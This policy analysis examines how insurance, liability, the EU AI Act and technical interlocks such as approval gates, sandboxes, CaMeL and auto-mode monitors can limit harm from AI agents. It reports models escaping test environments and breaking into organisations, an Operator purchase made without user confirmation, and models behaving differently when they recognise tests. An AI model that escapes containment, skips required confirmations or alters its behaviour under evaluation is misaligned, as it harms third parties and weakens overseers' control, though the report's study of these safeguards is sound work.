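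In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) asks when insurers' efforts to prevent losses outweigh insured companies' tendency to be less careful. Trout works for an AI insurer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, but does not claim that insurance always improves safety. Trout expects insurance to work best on developers of the most advanced AI when the risk is a catastrophe that harms people other than their customers. Market pressure does little to prevent such catastrophes, and optimistic founders may underestimate them.

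Trout doesn't expect the market to provide this cover by itself, and proposes that governments require a few major developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably through one specialist insurer that the developers own together. A developer could not meet the requirement by insuring itself through its own subsidiary. The proposal follows the example of American Nuclear Insurers, which employs nuclear engineers, inspects power plants and bases premiums partly on the results.

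Trout thinks a broad insurance requirement covering many companies and small accidents would work less well. Insurers would compete for customers and wait for claims before working out the risks, and the largest developers would insure themselves. Trout also prefers strict liability to negligence, because under negligence insurers would have more reason to bring careless companies up to the industry's usual standard than to raise it.

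Insurers may have more scope to improve everyday products, such as an invoice agent, than Trout suggests. Trout's analysis implies that insurance would do least for these products, because Trout expects customers to press developers to prevent small accidents. But customers often cannot tell which agents have good controls, and Trout treats such gaps in information as a problem insurers might correct. Small developers are also more likely to be judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the damages they owe.

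Many insurers are trying to avoid AI risks. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes three standard exclusions from the insurance data company Verisk that let insurers remove generative AI from general liability policies. One of them, CG 35 08, excludes injury and property damage from the coverage for a company's products. Verisk's definition of generative AI includes any trained system that can create text or code, according to Big “I”'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. The exclusion would therefore apply to agents built on language models, and a developer whose policy contains it could have no insurance for the care home resident's injury.

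The insurer Berkley has gone further. National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions* quotes its exclusion for "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence", which applies to policies covering directors and professional mistakes, among others. Lucas (2026) reports in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* that exclusions were still spreading in November. Other policies do not mention AI, and Rosanes (2026) notes in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* that this could lead to disputes over claims.

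Cyber insurers have mostly clarified their policies instead of adding exclusions, according to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026). However, some may not count it as a cyber event when an agent works as designed but makes a costly decision. For example, they might not cover the loss if an invoice agent uses its own valid login to pay a thief.

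An insurance exclusion that applies whether or not an agent has an approval gate does little to encourage the developer to add one, especially if the developer is judgment-proof. Specialist AI policies could do more. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* lists Munich Re, Armilla and several start-ups among the sellers, with coverage limits of $2 million to $50 million. Insurance Journal (2026) reports a prediction that some general insurers will also cover AI for an extra premium.

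The closest example of insurance tied to an interlock is Harbor, a San Francisco start-up that plans to monitor all of a company's agents, block bad actions before they happen and insure the remaining risk, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). Harbor would have a direct financial interest in making the blocking work. But conditions of cover can hurt victims. If a deployer switched off a required gate, the insurer might refuse to pay, leaving the victim to rely on the deployer's own money.

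### Would developers stop at the minimum?

The main objection to safe harbours is that a developer that owes nothing once it has fitted the listed controls has little reason to add better ones. In the name-check example, a safe harbour for that check would let the developer spend 0.05 euros per payment and ignore the remaining losses, which would bring the total cost to 0.45 euros. An ordinary rule requiring the same check could lead the developer to fit the gate, for a total of 0.30 euros. In Kolstad and colleagues' model, a low minimum raises care only because courts can still demand more.

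US courts usually preserve that possibility. Complying with a safety rule counts in a company's favour but is not normally a complete defence, just as following industry practice did not protect the tug owners from liability in *The T.J. Hooper*. Kolstad and colleagues wrote in 1987 that no court accepted compliance as a complete defence to negligence. Complying with a rule that requires approval gates would therefore not normally protect a developer that ignored an obvious further precaution. The objection is strong against a full safe harbour but much weaker against negligence per se or the EU presumption, which apply only when a developer breaks a rule.

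Federal safety rules can sometimes block liability claims. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the US Supreme Court rejected a claim that a 1987 car should have had a driver's airbag. The federal standard had deliberately let manufacturers choose between airbags and other restraints, and the court held that state law could not take that choice away. If Congress gave agent developers a list of acceptable controls, courts might similarly reject claims that a developer should have chosen a better one. To avoid this, the law could state that compliance counts only as evidence, as the AI LEAD Act would.

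A partial safe harbour could still give developers some certainty. Texas, for instance, presumes that a manufacturer is not liable if its product met the relevant federal safety standard, but a victim can overcome this by showing that the standard was inadequate. A law on agents could do the same and give the protection an expiry date, so that regulators had to review the list of controls. It could also adapt the RISE Act's 30-day deadline. A developer that discovered a new way to trick its agent would then have to fix the problem as well as disclose it to keep its protection.

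## Can a rule say in advance which actions to block? The EU AI Act

A list of required controls is useful only if lawmakers know in advance which actions are dangerous. This is easy for a microwave oven, because running it with the door open is always dangerous. An agent's actions are harder to classify. Paying $40,000 to a new bank account is routine if the supplier has changed banks, but it is theft if someone forged the email requesting the change. Deleting a database is harmless on a test copy but ruinous on the live system. The model may write the same request whether the action is safe or dangerous, so an interlock that checks only the request cannot distinguish the two.

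Supporters of liability can treat this as a reason to wait, since a court can look at the context after something has gone wrong. Supporters of rules can answer that a rule can work without defining fraud if it relies on a fact that software can easily check, such as whether the bank account is new, and leaves the rest to a person at an approval gate. This delays honest payments as well as fraudulent ones, and it works only for actions that involve such a fact. The two sides disagree partly about how many dangerous actions involve one.

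The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, lists uses of AI that could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. It requires developers of systems for those uses to manage the risks, but rarely specifies which actions to block.

### What developers of high-risk systems must do

The Act's most demanding design duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Most of these duties fall on the "provider", the company that develops a system and sells it under its own name. For an agent, the provider is normally the agent developer.

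Under Article 9, the developer must identify the risks, including those from foreseeable misuse, and keep doing so for as long as the system is in use. It must then follow the same order as under the EU's machinery rules: design changes as far as technically feasible, then controls, then information for deployers. The remaining risk must be "acceptable", a word the Act does not define. The Act also leaves unclear how much cost matters. The second control in the invoice example costs more than it saves, but it is technically feasible. However, Article 9 mentions an "appropriate balance" between measures, which a developer could cite as a reason to leave the control out.

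Article 14 requires developers to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand its limits, override its output, and halt it safely with a "stop" button or something similar. The button lets them shut the system down, but Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve actions before the system takes them. The developer may leave some oversight measures for the deployer to carry out.

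Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. A system must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, which the developer may achieve with backups or fail-safe plans. This requirement is much less specific than the US oven standard. Article 15 also requires protection against attackers who try to change a system's behaviour, which should include prompt injection.

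High-risk systems must also record events automatically. This partly addresses a weakness of liability, which can discourage developers from keeping logs. But for most of the listed uses, the developer assesses its own system's compliance, with no outside check of the design before sale.

These duties resemble those in negligence law, since a regulator deciding whether oversight was "appropriate" faces much the same question as a court deciding whether care was reasonable. The main differences are that the developer must do and document the work before selling the system, and that a regulator can act without waiting for a victim to sue. The developer still can't be sure whether a regulator will expect an approval gate.

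### One precise interlock

The exception is Article 14(5), which covers remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in camera footage against a database. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. This approval gate specifies the action and the number of approvers, so an inspector could check compliance from the records without deciding whether the oversight as a whole was adequate.

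Lawmakers could be this exact because they knew what the system would be used for, what its typical mistake was (a false match) and which step would cause harm (stopping or arresting the wrong person). They did not need to list every reason a match might be wrong. But the rule has a large gap, because EU or national lawmakers can waive the two-person check for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate, and the authorities in these areas are among the most likely users.

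A newer provision defines the harm precisely but leaves the safeguards less specific. From December 2026 the Act bans AI systems for making child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The ban also covers general image tools if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the developer lacks reasonable safeguards. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which added the ban, gives examples of suitable safeguards that range from refusal training to output filters. Context matters here too. Some sexual images are lawful if the person shown consented, so a tool intended for making them should include a reliable way to collect consent.

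The AI Act has no counterpart to Article 14(5) for payments to new bank accounts.

### Later dates and missing standards

Most of the high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, now Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed them. It entered into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices. Systems already on the market when the duties begin are generally exempt unless their design later changes significantly.

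The main reason for the delay is that the technical standards are late. In 2023 the Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write them, with an original deadline of April 2025. A developer that follows an official standard will be presumed to comply with the Act, so the standards could supply the detail that Articles 9, 14 and 15 lack, such as which kinds of action need an approval gate. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) explains that the postponement is meant to ensure that the necessary standards are in place first.

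This history supports the objection that rules lag behind technology. The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, before companies were selling agents built on language models. Its design duties will not apply to a recruitment agent until more than six and a half years after the proposal.

### Which agents are high-risk?

An AI system can be high-risk because it is a regulated product that needs an outside safety assessment, or a safety component of such a product. It can also be high-risk because its developer intends it for use in one of eight listed areas, which include education, employment, law enforcement and essential services. The classification therefore depends mostly on an agent's intended use, and much less on what it can do.

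| What the agent does | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pays a firm's invoices | No | Paying business bills is not a listed use |
| Ranks job applicants and rejects some | Yes | Recruitment is a listed use |
| Books interviews for applicants whom a person has chosen | Probably not | The Act exempts narrow procedural tasks that do not involve profiling people |
| Orders medicines for a care home in doses set by a doctor | Probably not | It automates an order and is not there to prevent injury |
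| Does whatever the user asks in a web browser | Possibly | It could carry out high-risk tasks unless the developer rules them out |

The invoice agent can empty a company's bank account, yet Articles 9, 14 and 15 do not apply to it. It may have to tell suppliers that they are dealing with an AI system, but the Act does not require its developer to limit its payments. An exam-marking program that only produces a score is high-risk, because the score can affect someone's education. This classification makes sense for a law about health, safety and fundamental rights, but it leaves out most of the financial harm that agents can do.

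The care home agent is a more surprising omission, since its mistakes could kill someone. The Digital Omnibus narrowed the meaning of "safety component" to systems whose developers intend them to prevent or reduce danger, and expressly excluded systems intended only for automation, convenience or efficiency. The agent might still count as a medical device if it calculated doses itself.

The law clearly covers the recruitment agent. The European Commission's official overview, *AI Act*, gives CV-sorting software as an example of a high-risk system. Suppose the agent reads 2,000 applications and e-mails rejections to 1,900 people. Its developer could hold the rejections until a manager approves them, or could provide a screen that shows the rankings and a stop button. Either design might satisfy Article 14, but with the second, all 1,900 e-mails could go out before the manager looked at the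 screen. EU data protection law separately restricts significant decisions that involve no human judgment, which gives the developer another reason to require approval.

General-purpose agents are harder to classify. Gardhouse and colleagues describe draft guidelines from May 2026 in which the Commission treats a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its developer explicitly excludes high-risk uses in its instructions, contracts and terms of service. A disclaimer is not enough if the same materials show that such uses are feasible and foreseeable. If the final guidelines keep this test, the developer of a browser agent will have to accept the high-risk duties or make the exclusion credible by narrowing the product, for example by blocking the agent from recruitment websites.

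A deployer can also turn an ordinary agent into a high-risk one. A firm that adapts an invoice agent to rank job applicants, for example, takes on the provider's duties. The original developer must then share technical documents, known failures and access for testing, unless it had clearly ruled out such a change. A developer can therefore avoid most of the burden by ruling out such changes in advance, while the duty to make the design safe passes to a customer that may be unable to change it.

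### Duties on the most capable models

A different part of the Act covers general-purpose AI models, which can perform many kinds of tasks and serve as the basis for many products. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning those that are at least as capable as the most advanced models and could cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

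Developers of these models must test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. These duties apply to the company that makes the model, not to an agent developer that builds on someone else's model.

A Code of Practice, finished in July 2025, sets out how developers can meet these duties. Signing is voluntary, but companies that follow the code can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control.

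The code deals with agents more directly than the rest of the Act. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, developers must test what models can do with tools and surrounding software, not just how they answer single questions. They must also consider whether a model could learn as it works or collude with other AI systems. They then decide whether the risk is acceptable, leaving a safety margin for uncertainty. If it is not, they must restrict the model or hold it back, add safeguards and assess it again. The developer chooses the safeguards, which may include access controls, gradual release and controls on agents.

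Other parts of the code concern how a company organises its work. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) analyses a commitment under which developers must make particular people responsible for overseeing, owning, monitoring and checking risks. This could improve a developer's decisions, but the developer could fulfil the commitment without adding any interlock.

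One theft of $40,000 is far too small to be a systemic risk. A flaw in a popular model might qualify if it led agents at thousands of firms to pay the same thief. Otherwise, neither the high-risk rules nor the rules on models require the invoice agent's developer to add an approval gate.

### Does the Act suit agents?

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act suits systems with stable, well-defined tasks, which agents often lack. Accuracy is easy to measure for a program that labels images but much harder to define for an agent that allocates scarce housing assistance, where efficiency, fairness and local priorities may conflict. They consider robustness the most useful of the Act's performance requirements, though difficult to achieve.

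Anthropic's experiment with having its Claude model run an office vending machine illustrates the problem. The agent found suppliers and managed stock, but it also sold metal cubes below cost and gave large discounts to employees who asked for them. A later version did better in Anthropic's offices, but at the *Wall Street Journal* the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish.

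The example is a good argument against relying on accuracy tests, but a weaker one against interlocks. A ban on selling below cost would have protected the shop from some bad deals, but also blocked an ordinary clearance sale. A spending cap would have limited the losses without anyone having to define a sensible purchase.

The paper also questions whether the oversight rules can work for products meant to operate with little supervision. A person who must watch an agent constantly saves little time by using it, and one who checks only occasionally may press the stop button too late. Some models also behave differently when they appear to recognise a test, which weakens testing before sale but not a spending cap.

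The Commission maintains that the existing law is sufficient. In September 2026 a spokesperson said the EU had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards, according to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, repeated in October that the Act can deal with the risks of autonomous agents, according to the interviewer in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026). In a published answer on how the Act covers agents, the Commission also explains that an agent contains a general-purpose model and usually counts as an AI system.

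That answers whether the law covers agents. Gardhouse and colleagues agree that it covers most of them, but they object that its requirements fit agents badly. The Commission's answer also does not specify which actions need a gate.

### The Commission's powers

The duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, evaluate models, restrict their availability in the EU, and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It can also have a model withdrawn or recalled.

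To use these powers, the Commission has to know what is happening inside the companies. The Next Web reports that the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, has had trouble getting access to some advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos. Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead negotiator on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face breach "from a corporate blog".

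Incident reports should help, but Soares writes that OpenAI failed to file a required report about an escape in May that involved RubyGems, a service for sharing software. The reporting duty also depends on serious harm. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that it is unclear when a developer must report unintended behavior by an agent if it causes no measurable damage.

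The AI Office supervises AI systems whose developer also makes the underlying model, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). National authorities supervise most others. ChatGPT Agent would therefore come under the AI Office, while HubSpot's Breeze, which runs on an OpenAI model, would normally come under a national authority. That authority could examine HubSpot's templates but would have to rely on the AI Office to act on the model.

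### Does the research exemption cover tests that go wrong?

The first major dispute over these powers concerns models that were still being tested. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, and Anthropic then disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during cybersecurity tests. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development from the Act until a system or model goes on the market or into service. Article 2(6) also exempts systems and models that exist solely for scientific research and development.

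Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". Scannell thinks it would be a stretch to treat an agent that escapes from a test as having gone into service. A Commission official replied that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but could once a model escaped and affected the EU market. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports both views and adds that the Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

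The comparison makes a good case for having such a law, but it does not settle what the present one covers. Article 2(8) excludes "testing in real world conditions" from the exemption, which would help the Commission if an accidental break-in counted as such testing. But *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* describes this testing as planned and temporary, with human participants and official approval, and an accidental break-in does not fit that description well.

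The Commission might do better to argue that a company had already put the model to use internally. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, notes that "putting into service" includes supplying a system for one's own use in the EU. On this reading, the Act covers a system once employees use it in their work, unless its sole purpose is scientific research. It does not cover earlier experiments. If all the employees are in the United States, the Commission would also have to argue, for example, that people in the EU use the system's output.

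This could matter a great deal in OpenAI's case. Andrš (2026) notes in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that, according to OpenAI's technical report, the model with the broadest confirmed role in the breach was a research model available only inside the company. If OpenAI's staff were already using that model for ordinary work, the Commission has a reasonable argument under Pistillo's reading. If they were only experimenting with it, Scannell's reading seems closer to the text.

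The Commission also told Soares that the duties on advanced models run from the start of a model's main training until its retirement. The Code of Practice likewise requires developers to assess risks during development. The argument for applying the duties during development is strong for models that a company later sells, because the company could otherwise ignore the most dangerous stage of development, but much weaker for a model that never reaches the market.

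The interlock in these cases is network isolation. If the exemption covers these escapes, the Act gives a developer little reason to improve the isolation of a model it never intends to sell. Any legal pressure to do so would have to come from liability or other laws.

### The planned investigations

Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that the Commission was in talks with both companies by 31 July. The companies handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. On 14 October, Virkkunen announced that the AI Office had begun enforcement with such requests. The AI Office is asking, among other things, whether developers run models in environments the models cannot break out of, according to Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The Commission is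 thus already asking about a specific interlock that the Act does not mention.

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could begin that month or be delayed until January. Bloomberg's sources said the breaches might count as failures to assess risk during internal research. The Commission said publicly only that it was still assessing the companies' replies, according to Stanciuc (2026), *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, published on 6 December.

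An investigation could produce more precise requirements than the Act contains. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that threatening to take a model off the market has limits, because a developer can say it has fixed the problem or switched to another model. Pandit wants regulators to clarify which safeguards they could require, and suggests these might include restricting internet access until the developer fixes the safety problems. That would be an interlock, but regulators would be choosing it after an escape.

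## Do technical limits stay in place once people use them?

A rule requiring interlocks prevents harm only while the interlocks are switched on. Supporters of such rules tend to assume that a control keeps working once a developer has installed it. Critics expect users and deployers to switch off controls that slow them down. If the critics are right, a law could put an approval step in every agent that handles invoices and still leave most payments unchecked.

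The microwave oven supports the first view, but it is an easy case because hardly anyone wants to run an oven with its door open. An approval gate, by contrast, interrupts a clerk who is trying to finish a job. Interlocks on cars and factory machines have also interrupted people, and many people got rid of them.

### The seat-belt interlock

In the early 1970s, many American drivers did not wear their cars' seat belts. From 15 August 1973, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) required an ignition interlock in every passenger vehicle of the 1974 model year. According to the National Academies' *Buckling Up* (2004), the car would start only if the driver was seated and the belts were either latched or pulled out more than four inches. A warning sounded if someone unfastened a belt during the trip.

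Drivers had silenced earlier reminder systems by leaving the seat belt fastened behind them or tying a knot in it. Supporters of the rule hoped the interlock would stop both tricks. In 1975 the researcher Leon Robertson reported that drivers wore belts more often in cars with the interlock than in older models with only a light and a buzzer.

But many drivers hated the interlock. TIME's *SAFETY* described the "volume and vehemence" of the letters that reached members of the House, who voted 339 to 49 to end the requirement. President Gerald Ford signed the law ending it, the U.S. Congress' *Motor Vehicle and Schoolbus Safety Amendments of 1974* (1974), on 27 October 1974. The White House's memo *Enrolled Bill S. 355* (1974) lists a ban on interlock and continuous buzzer systems as the bill's first provision. NHTSA deleted the interlock requirement two days after the signing, so it had lasted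 little more than fourteen months.

Congress objected to a machine that enforced seat belt use on every trip, even when someone was only moving the car up the driveway, rather than to seat belts themselves. In the *Statement on Signing the Motor Vehicle and School bus Safety Amendments* (Ford, 1974), the president still urged Americans to "buckle up for safety". A law that required approval for every payment, however small, would provoke a similar reaction.

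NHTSA also explained, in a later letter about the interlock and the buzzer, that its standard had specified what manufacturers must install at the factory and did not govern whether a dealer or anyone else disconnected it. The 1974 Act barred manufacturers, dealers and repair shops from knowingly disabling required safety devices, but it made an exception for the seat-belt interlock and left owners free to disable devices themselves.

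In one respect, the problem is worse with agents than with cars. A driver who disconnected an interlock mainly risked his own safety, but a clerk who turns off an agent's approval gate saves time and leaves the employer or a stranger to bear the loss. However, an employer can order clerks to leave the gate on, and the developer can allow only a manager to change the setting.

### Bypassed machine guards

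Factories have the same division between the worker who is in a hurry and the employer who is responsible. German accident investigators kept finding machine guards that someone had deliberately disabled, but accident statistics did not record this. The country's statutory accident insurers, whose umbrella organisation is now called DGUV, therefore commissioned *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery* (Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues, 2006). The study used two questionnaires, a general one for safety experts and a detailed one for particular machines.

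The metal industry alone had about 133,000 companies, so inspecting every workplace was not feasible. Instead, people were asked in the general questionnaire to estimate how common bypassing was. The results in the full German report, published by DGUV, come from 940 replies collected in 2004. About 65% of the replies came from inspectors or companies' own safety specialists, and the rest from other people on training courses.

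*Bypassing and defeating protective devices of machines* (Lüken, Paridon and Windemuth, 2006) reports that respondents estimated, on average, that just under 37% of protective devices were bypassed, 14% permanently and 23% temporarily. Companies' own safety specialists gave a lower estimate of almost a third. Respondents also thought that about a third of companies tolerated the practice.

When asked for reasons, people most often mentioned time. Faster work made up about 22% of the answers, time or performance pressure 14%, and higher output 7%.

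For the second questionnaire, inspectors recorded 202 actual cases that they found or that staff pointed out. Laziness was only part of the explanation. Workers often could not see the process properly with the guard in place, and some jobs, including some maintenance, were impossible without bypassing it. According to a DGUV press release, most of the machines were recent models with the CE mark, by which a manufacturer declares that a product meets EU requirements. Some suppliers had even explained how to bypass the guard and provided the tools.

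These figures are estimates rather than counts, made by people who work on guard safety, and the 202 cases probably overrepresent bypasses that are easy to see. Even so, it is hard to believe that bypassing was rare. But the same estimates imply that 63% of the guards were working as intended, which is much better than having no guards.

A second survey, from 2020 to 2022, suggests that the problem has persisted. In DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, 839 respondents estimated that people bypassed safeguards on 27.2% of machines, including 10% with a permanent bypass. The estimate for wood and metal companies was 39.6%. The two surveys aren't directly comparable, because the first asked about protective devices in metalworking and the second about machines in many industries. Most respondents to the second survey believed that bypassing had declined over ten years.

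The later survey is more useful for its detail:

- People bypassed safeguards most often while clearing faults, setting up a machine or repairing it. These are jobs in which someone needs to watch the machine move.
- About 45% of respondents said that people frequently or permanently bypassed movable guards, compared with 15% for devices such as light barriers, which get in the way less.
- Half knew of a case in which a manager had been aware of the bypass. Where managers tolerated it, the estimated share of affected machines was 33%, against 22.9% elsewhere.

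Whether a guard stays in place depends a lot on its design and on the boss. A law that only requires the manufacturer to fit the guard doesn't address either of these.

### How ISO 14119 responds

Under EN 1088, the older European standard on interlocks, workers were not supposed to be able to defeat an interlock by hand or with a readily available object, such as a coin or a screw. Making an interlock harder to bypass does little to remove workers' reasons for bypassing it.

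Ralf Apfeld, one of the researchers behind the 2006 study, set out a different order of priorities in KANBrief's *Machine safety* (2012). Designers should first remove the incentive to bypass a guard, then make bypassing harder, such as with a switch that responds only to its own coded key, and finally have the machine's controls detect any bypass. The article argues that it is foreseeable that people will bypass a guard that obstructs their work, and EU law already required manufacturers to consider foreseeable misuse.

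ISO 14119, the international standard that replaced EN 1088 in 2013, takes much the same approach. The designer has to assess whether people will have a motive to defeat the interlock, and remove or reduce that motive if possible. One way is to add a setup mode in which the machine runs slowly with the guard open. If a motive remains, the designer must add obstacles, such as placing the switch out of reach, fixing it so that it is hard to remove, or using coded parts. The standard includes a table for judging the motive task by task, and DGUV offers a similar matrix.

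An agent developer could fill in such a table. For the invoice agent, the tasks might include making the weekly payment run, paying an urgent bill while the approver is on holiday, and correcting a duplicate payment. The urgent bill is the most likely to make someone switch off the gate for good. Letting the firm name a deputy approver would remove that motive, and would probably protect the firm better than hiding the setting.

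### Approval fatigue in Claude Code

The best data on approval gates for agents come from Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. Claude Code originally asked for permission before changing a file or running most commands. In October 2025, Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* warned of "approval fatigue", when users stop paying close attention to what they approve. Gomes and McPeak describe the same problem in Cursor, another coding tool, in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*.

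Later figures support this. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reported that users accepted 93% of permission requests, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported 97%. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks turned off, and 62% of users had at some point either turned the checks off or told the agent not to ask again about commands.

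Experienced users are more likely to let an agent run without any approvals. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that users who had completed fewer than 50 sessions did this in roughly 20% of sessions, while those who had completed about 750 did it in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users supervise differently, by watching the agent and stepping in when something goes wrong.

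That is plausible for programming, where people can test the work and usually undo it. It is less reassuring for payments, because the money may be gone before anyone interrupts the agent.

A 97% approval rate does not by itself prove carelessness, because a careful person would also approve nearly all requests if nearly all were harmless. Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers is much stronger evidence. The testers worked on coding tasks and did not know what the study was measuring. The researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which would not actually run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when the command came early in a session, compared with about 5% after 50 or more requests.

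The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Low stakes are a weaker explanation for the decline during a session, because the testers had just as little to lose at the beginning.

These results affect whether a gate is worth its cost. The earlier invoice example assumed that clerks would catch 80% of bad payments, which lowered the expected loss from 0.50 to 0.10 euros per payment. If they caught only 13.6%, the expected loss would still be about 0.43 euros. The firm would be better off without the gate, because it would save about 0.07 euros per payment and cost 0.20. Clerks would have to catch at least 40% of bad payments for the gate to cover its cost.

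Asking less often could change the result. Suppose that one payment in 100 goes to a new account, and that every theft involves such a payment. A gate on those payments alone would cost an average of 0.002 euros per payment. A firm that pays 100 bills a day would ask its clerk one question a day, and one question in 100 would involve a theft, instead of one in 10,000. The clerk would have more time and more reason to check each payment in question.

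Claude Code's users seem to pay more attention to larger and rarer decisions. When the agent presents a plan for a whole task, they reject it 39% of the time. Some of those rejections will be about quality rather than danger, but they show that people don't approve everything out of habit.

### The eggs that Operator bought

A gate can also fail when nobody has switched it off. Operator, a web-browsing agent that OpenAI released in January 2025, was supposed to ask the user before it completed a purchase or sent an e-mail. The *Operator System Card* (2025) reports that in tests on 607 tasks, the agent asked in an average of 92% of the cases where it should have.

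Geoffrey Fowler, a Washington Post columnist, soon encountered one of the exceptions. In his column *I let ChatGPT's new 'agent' manage my life* (2025), he describes asking Operator to find the cheapest dozen eggs available for delivery. To search, it needed to log in to grocery services that held his credit card details. It then bought a dozen eggs on Instacart without asking him, for $31.43 including fees and a tip. Fowler learned of the purchase from a credit card alert. OpenAI acknowledged that Operator had made a mistake and fallen short of its safeguards.

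OpenAI had only trained Operator to ask for confirmation, so the shop would accept the order whether or not Operator had asked. Training can make skipped confirmations less common. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that, in the company's tests, Operator's successor asked for confirmation in 91% of all relevant cases and 100% of financial transactions. That is a good record, but only a hold on the order by Instacart or the card company would have made an unconfirmed purchase impossible.

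Operator had one safeguard closer to an interlock. On some sensitive websites, such as e-mail services, it paused whenever the user became inactive or left the page. Like the seat-belt interlock, this safeguard made the user do something before the machine would run. People would also be tempted to remove this kind of control, because the point of having an agent is to do something else while it works.

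### Limits that don't need constant approval

Developers have responded to approval fatigue by setting a boundary and letting the agent work freely inside it. Claude Code's sandbox, which Anthropic introduced in October 2025, lets the agent change files only in its working folder and connect only to approved internet addresses. The operating system enforces these limits on the agent and any program it starts. The network limit depends on the file limit, because an agent that could change any file could tamper with the system that restricts its network access. The agent asks the user for permission only when it needs something outside the boundary. In Anthropic's internal use, this reduced permission requests by 84%.

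The boundary matters even more when users can't judge the requests. A programmer can usually tell what a command does, but an office worker may not. *How we contain Claude across products* explains that Anthropic therefore took a stricter approach with Claude Cowork, its agent for general office work. Cowork runs code inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer that can reach only the folders the user has chosen. The user's passwords stay outside it. Nobody has to approve each command, because the commands can do only limited damage.

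Such limits have drawbacks. Someone has to reconfigure a sandbox whenever the agent needs a new capability, and some tasks do not work inside one. In early versions of Cowork, the whole product was unusable if the virtual machine failed to start, so Anthropic moved part of the agent outside it. Isolation also prevents a company's security software from monitoring what the agent does. If the agent needs access to the bank to do its job, a sandbox cannot distinguish a good payment from a bad one.

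CaMeL, a research design from 2025, addresses that last problem. Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich described it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. Applied to the invoice agent, it would work as follows:

1. One model sees only the clerk's instruction, for example to pay this week's bills, and writes a short program for doing it.
2. A second model reads the bills and extracts details such as the amount. It has no tools, so it cannot pay anyone.
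3. Ordinary software runs the program and keeps track of where each piece of information came from.
4. Before each payment, the software checks a policy. If the account number came from an e-mail and not from the firm's list of suppliers, it can block the payment or ask the clerk.

Text hidden in a bill cannot add a step to the program, because the model that writes the program never reads the bill. A forged amount could still get through if the policy allowed it. The researchers tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks that includes attempted attacks. They first reported that it completed 67% of the tasks with its security guarantees in place. A revised version of the paper reported 77%, compared with 84% for an agent without the protection, so the protected agent completed about one-twelfth fewer tasks. Somebody also has to write the policies, and policies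 that trigger too many questions bring back approval fatigue.

Claude Code's auto mode, released in 2026, gives up the guarantee for convenience. A second AI model checks risky actions before they happen and blocks those that seem dangerous or go beyond what the user wanted. It sees the user's messages and the proposed action but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot persuade it to approve the action. After a block, the agent looks for a safer method. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval.
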